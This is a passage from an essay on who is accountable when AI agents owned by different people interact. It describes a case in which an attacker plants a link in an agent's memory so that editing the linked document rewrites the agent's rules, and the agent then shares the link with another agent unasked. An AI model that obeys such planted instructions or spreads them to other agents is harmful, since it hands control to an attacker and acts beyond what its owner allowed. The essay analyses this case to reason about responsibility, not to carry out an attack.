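A safety lead needs authority over the whole team, but nobody may have it if the agents belong to different people. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, someone planted a link to an outside document in an agent's memory and could change the agent's rules by editing the document. The agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. The person who planted the link is plainly to blame, but responsibility would be harder to assign if there were no attacker.

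Suppose a customer's agent asks the shop for a refund, receives no confirmation and asks again under a new reference. The shop's agent treats the second request as a new claim and pays. Each owner has set sensible limits and tested their agent, but neither could have tested the two together.

Baum and colleagues explicitly leave cases like this one for later work. Their approach still extends to part of it, since each owner can answer for what their agent was allowed to request or pay. Neither owner can fully explain the interaction, so Medsker and Virmani's point about divided control applies most strongly here. Active responsibility is missing because nobody has the job of checking how the agents behave together. The most obvious candidate for that job is the payment company or marketplace that connects them, as it may be the only party able to see both sides.
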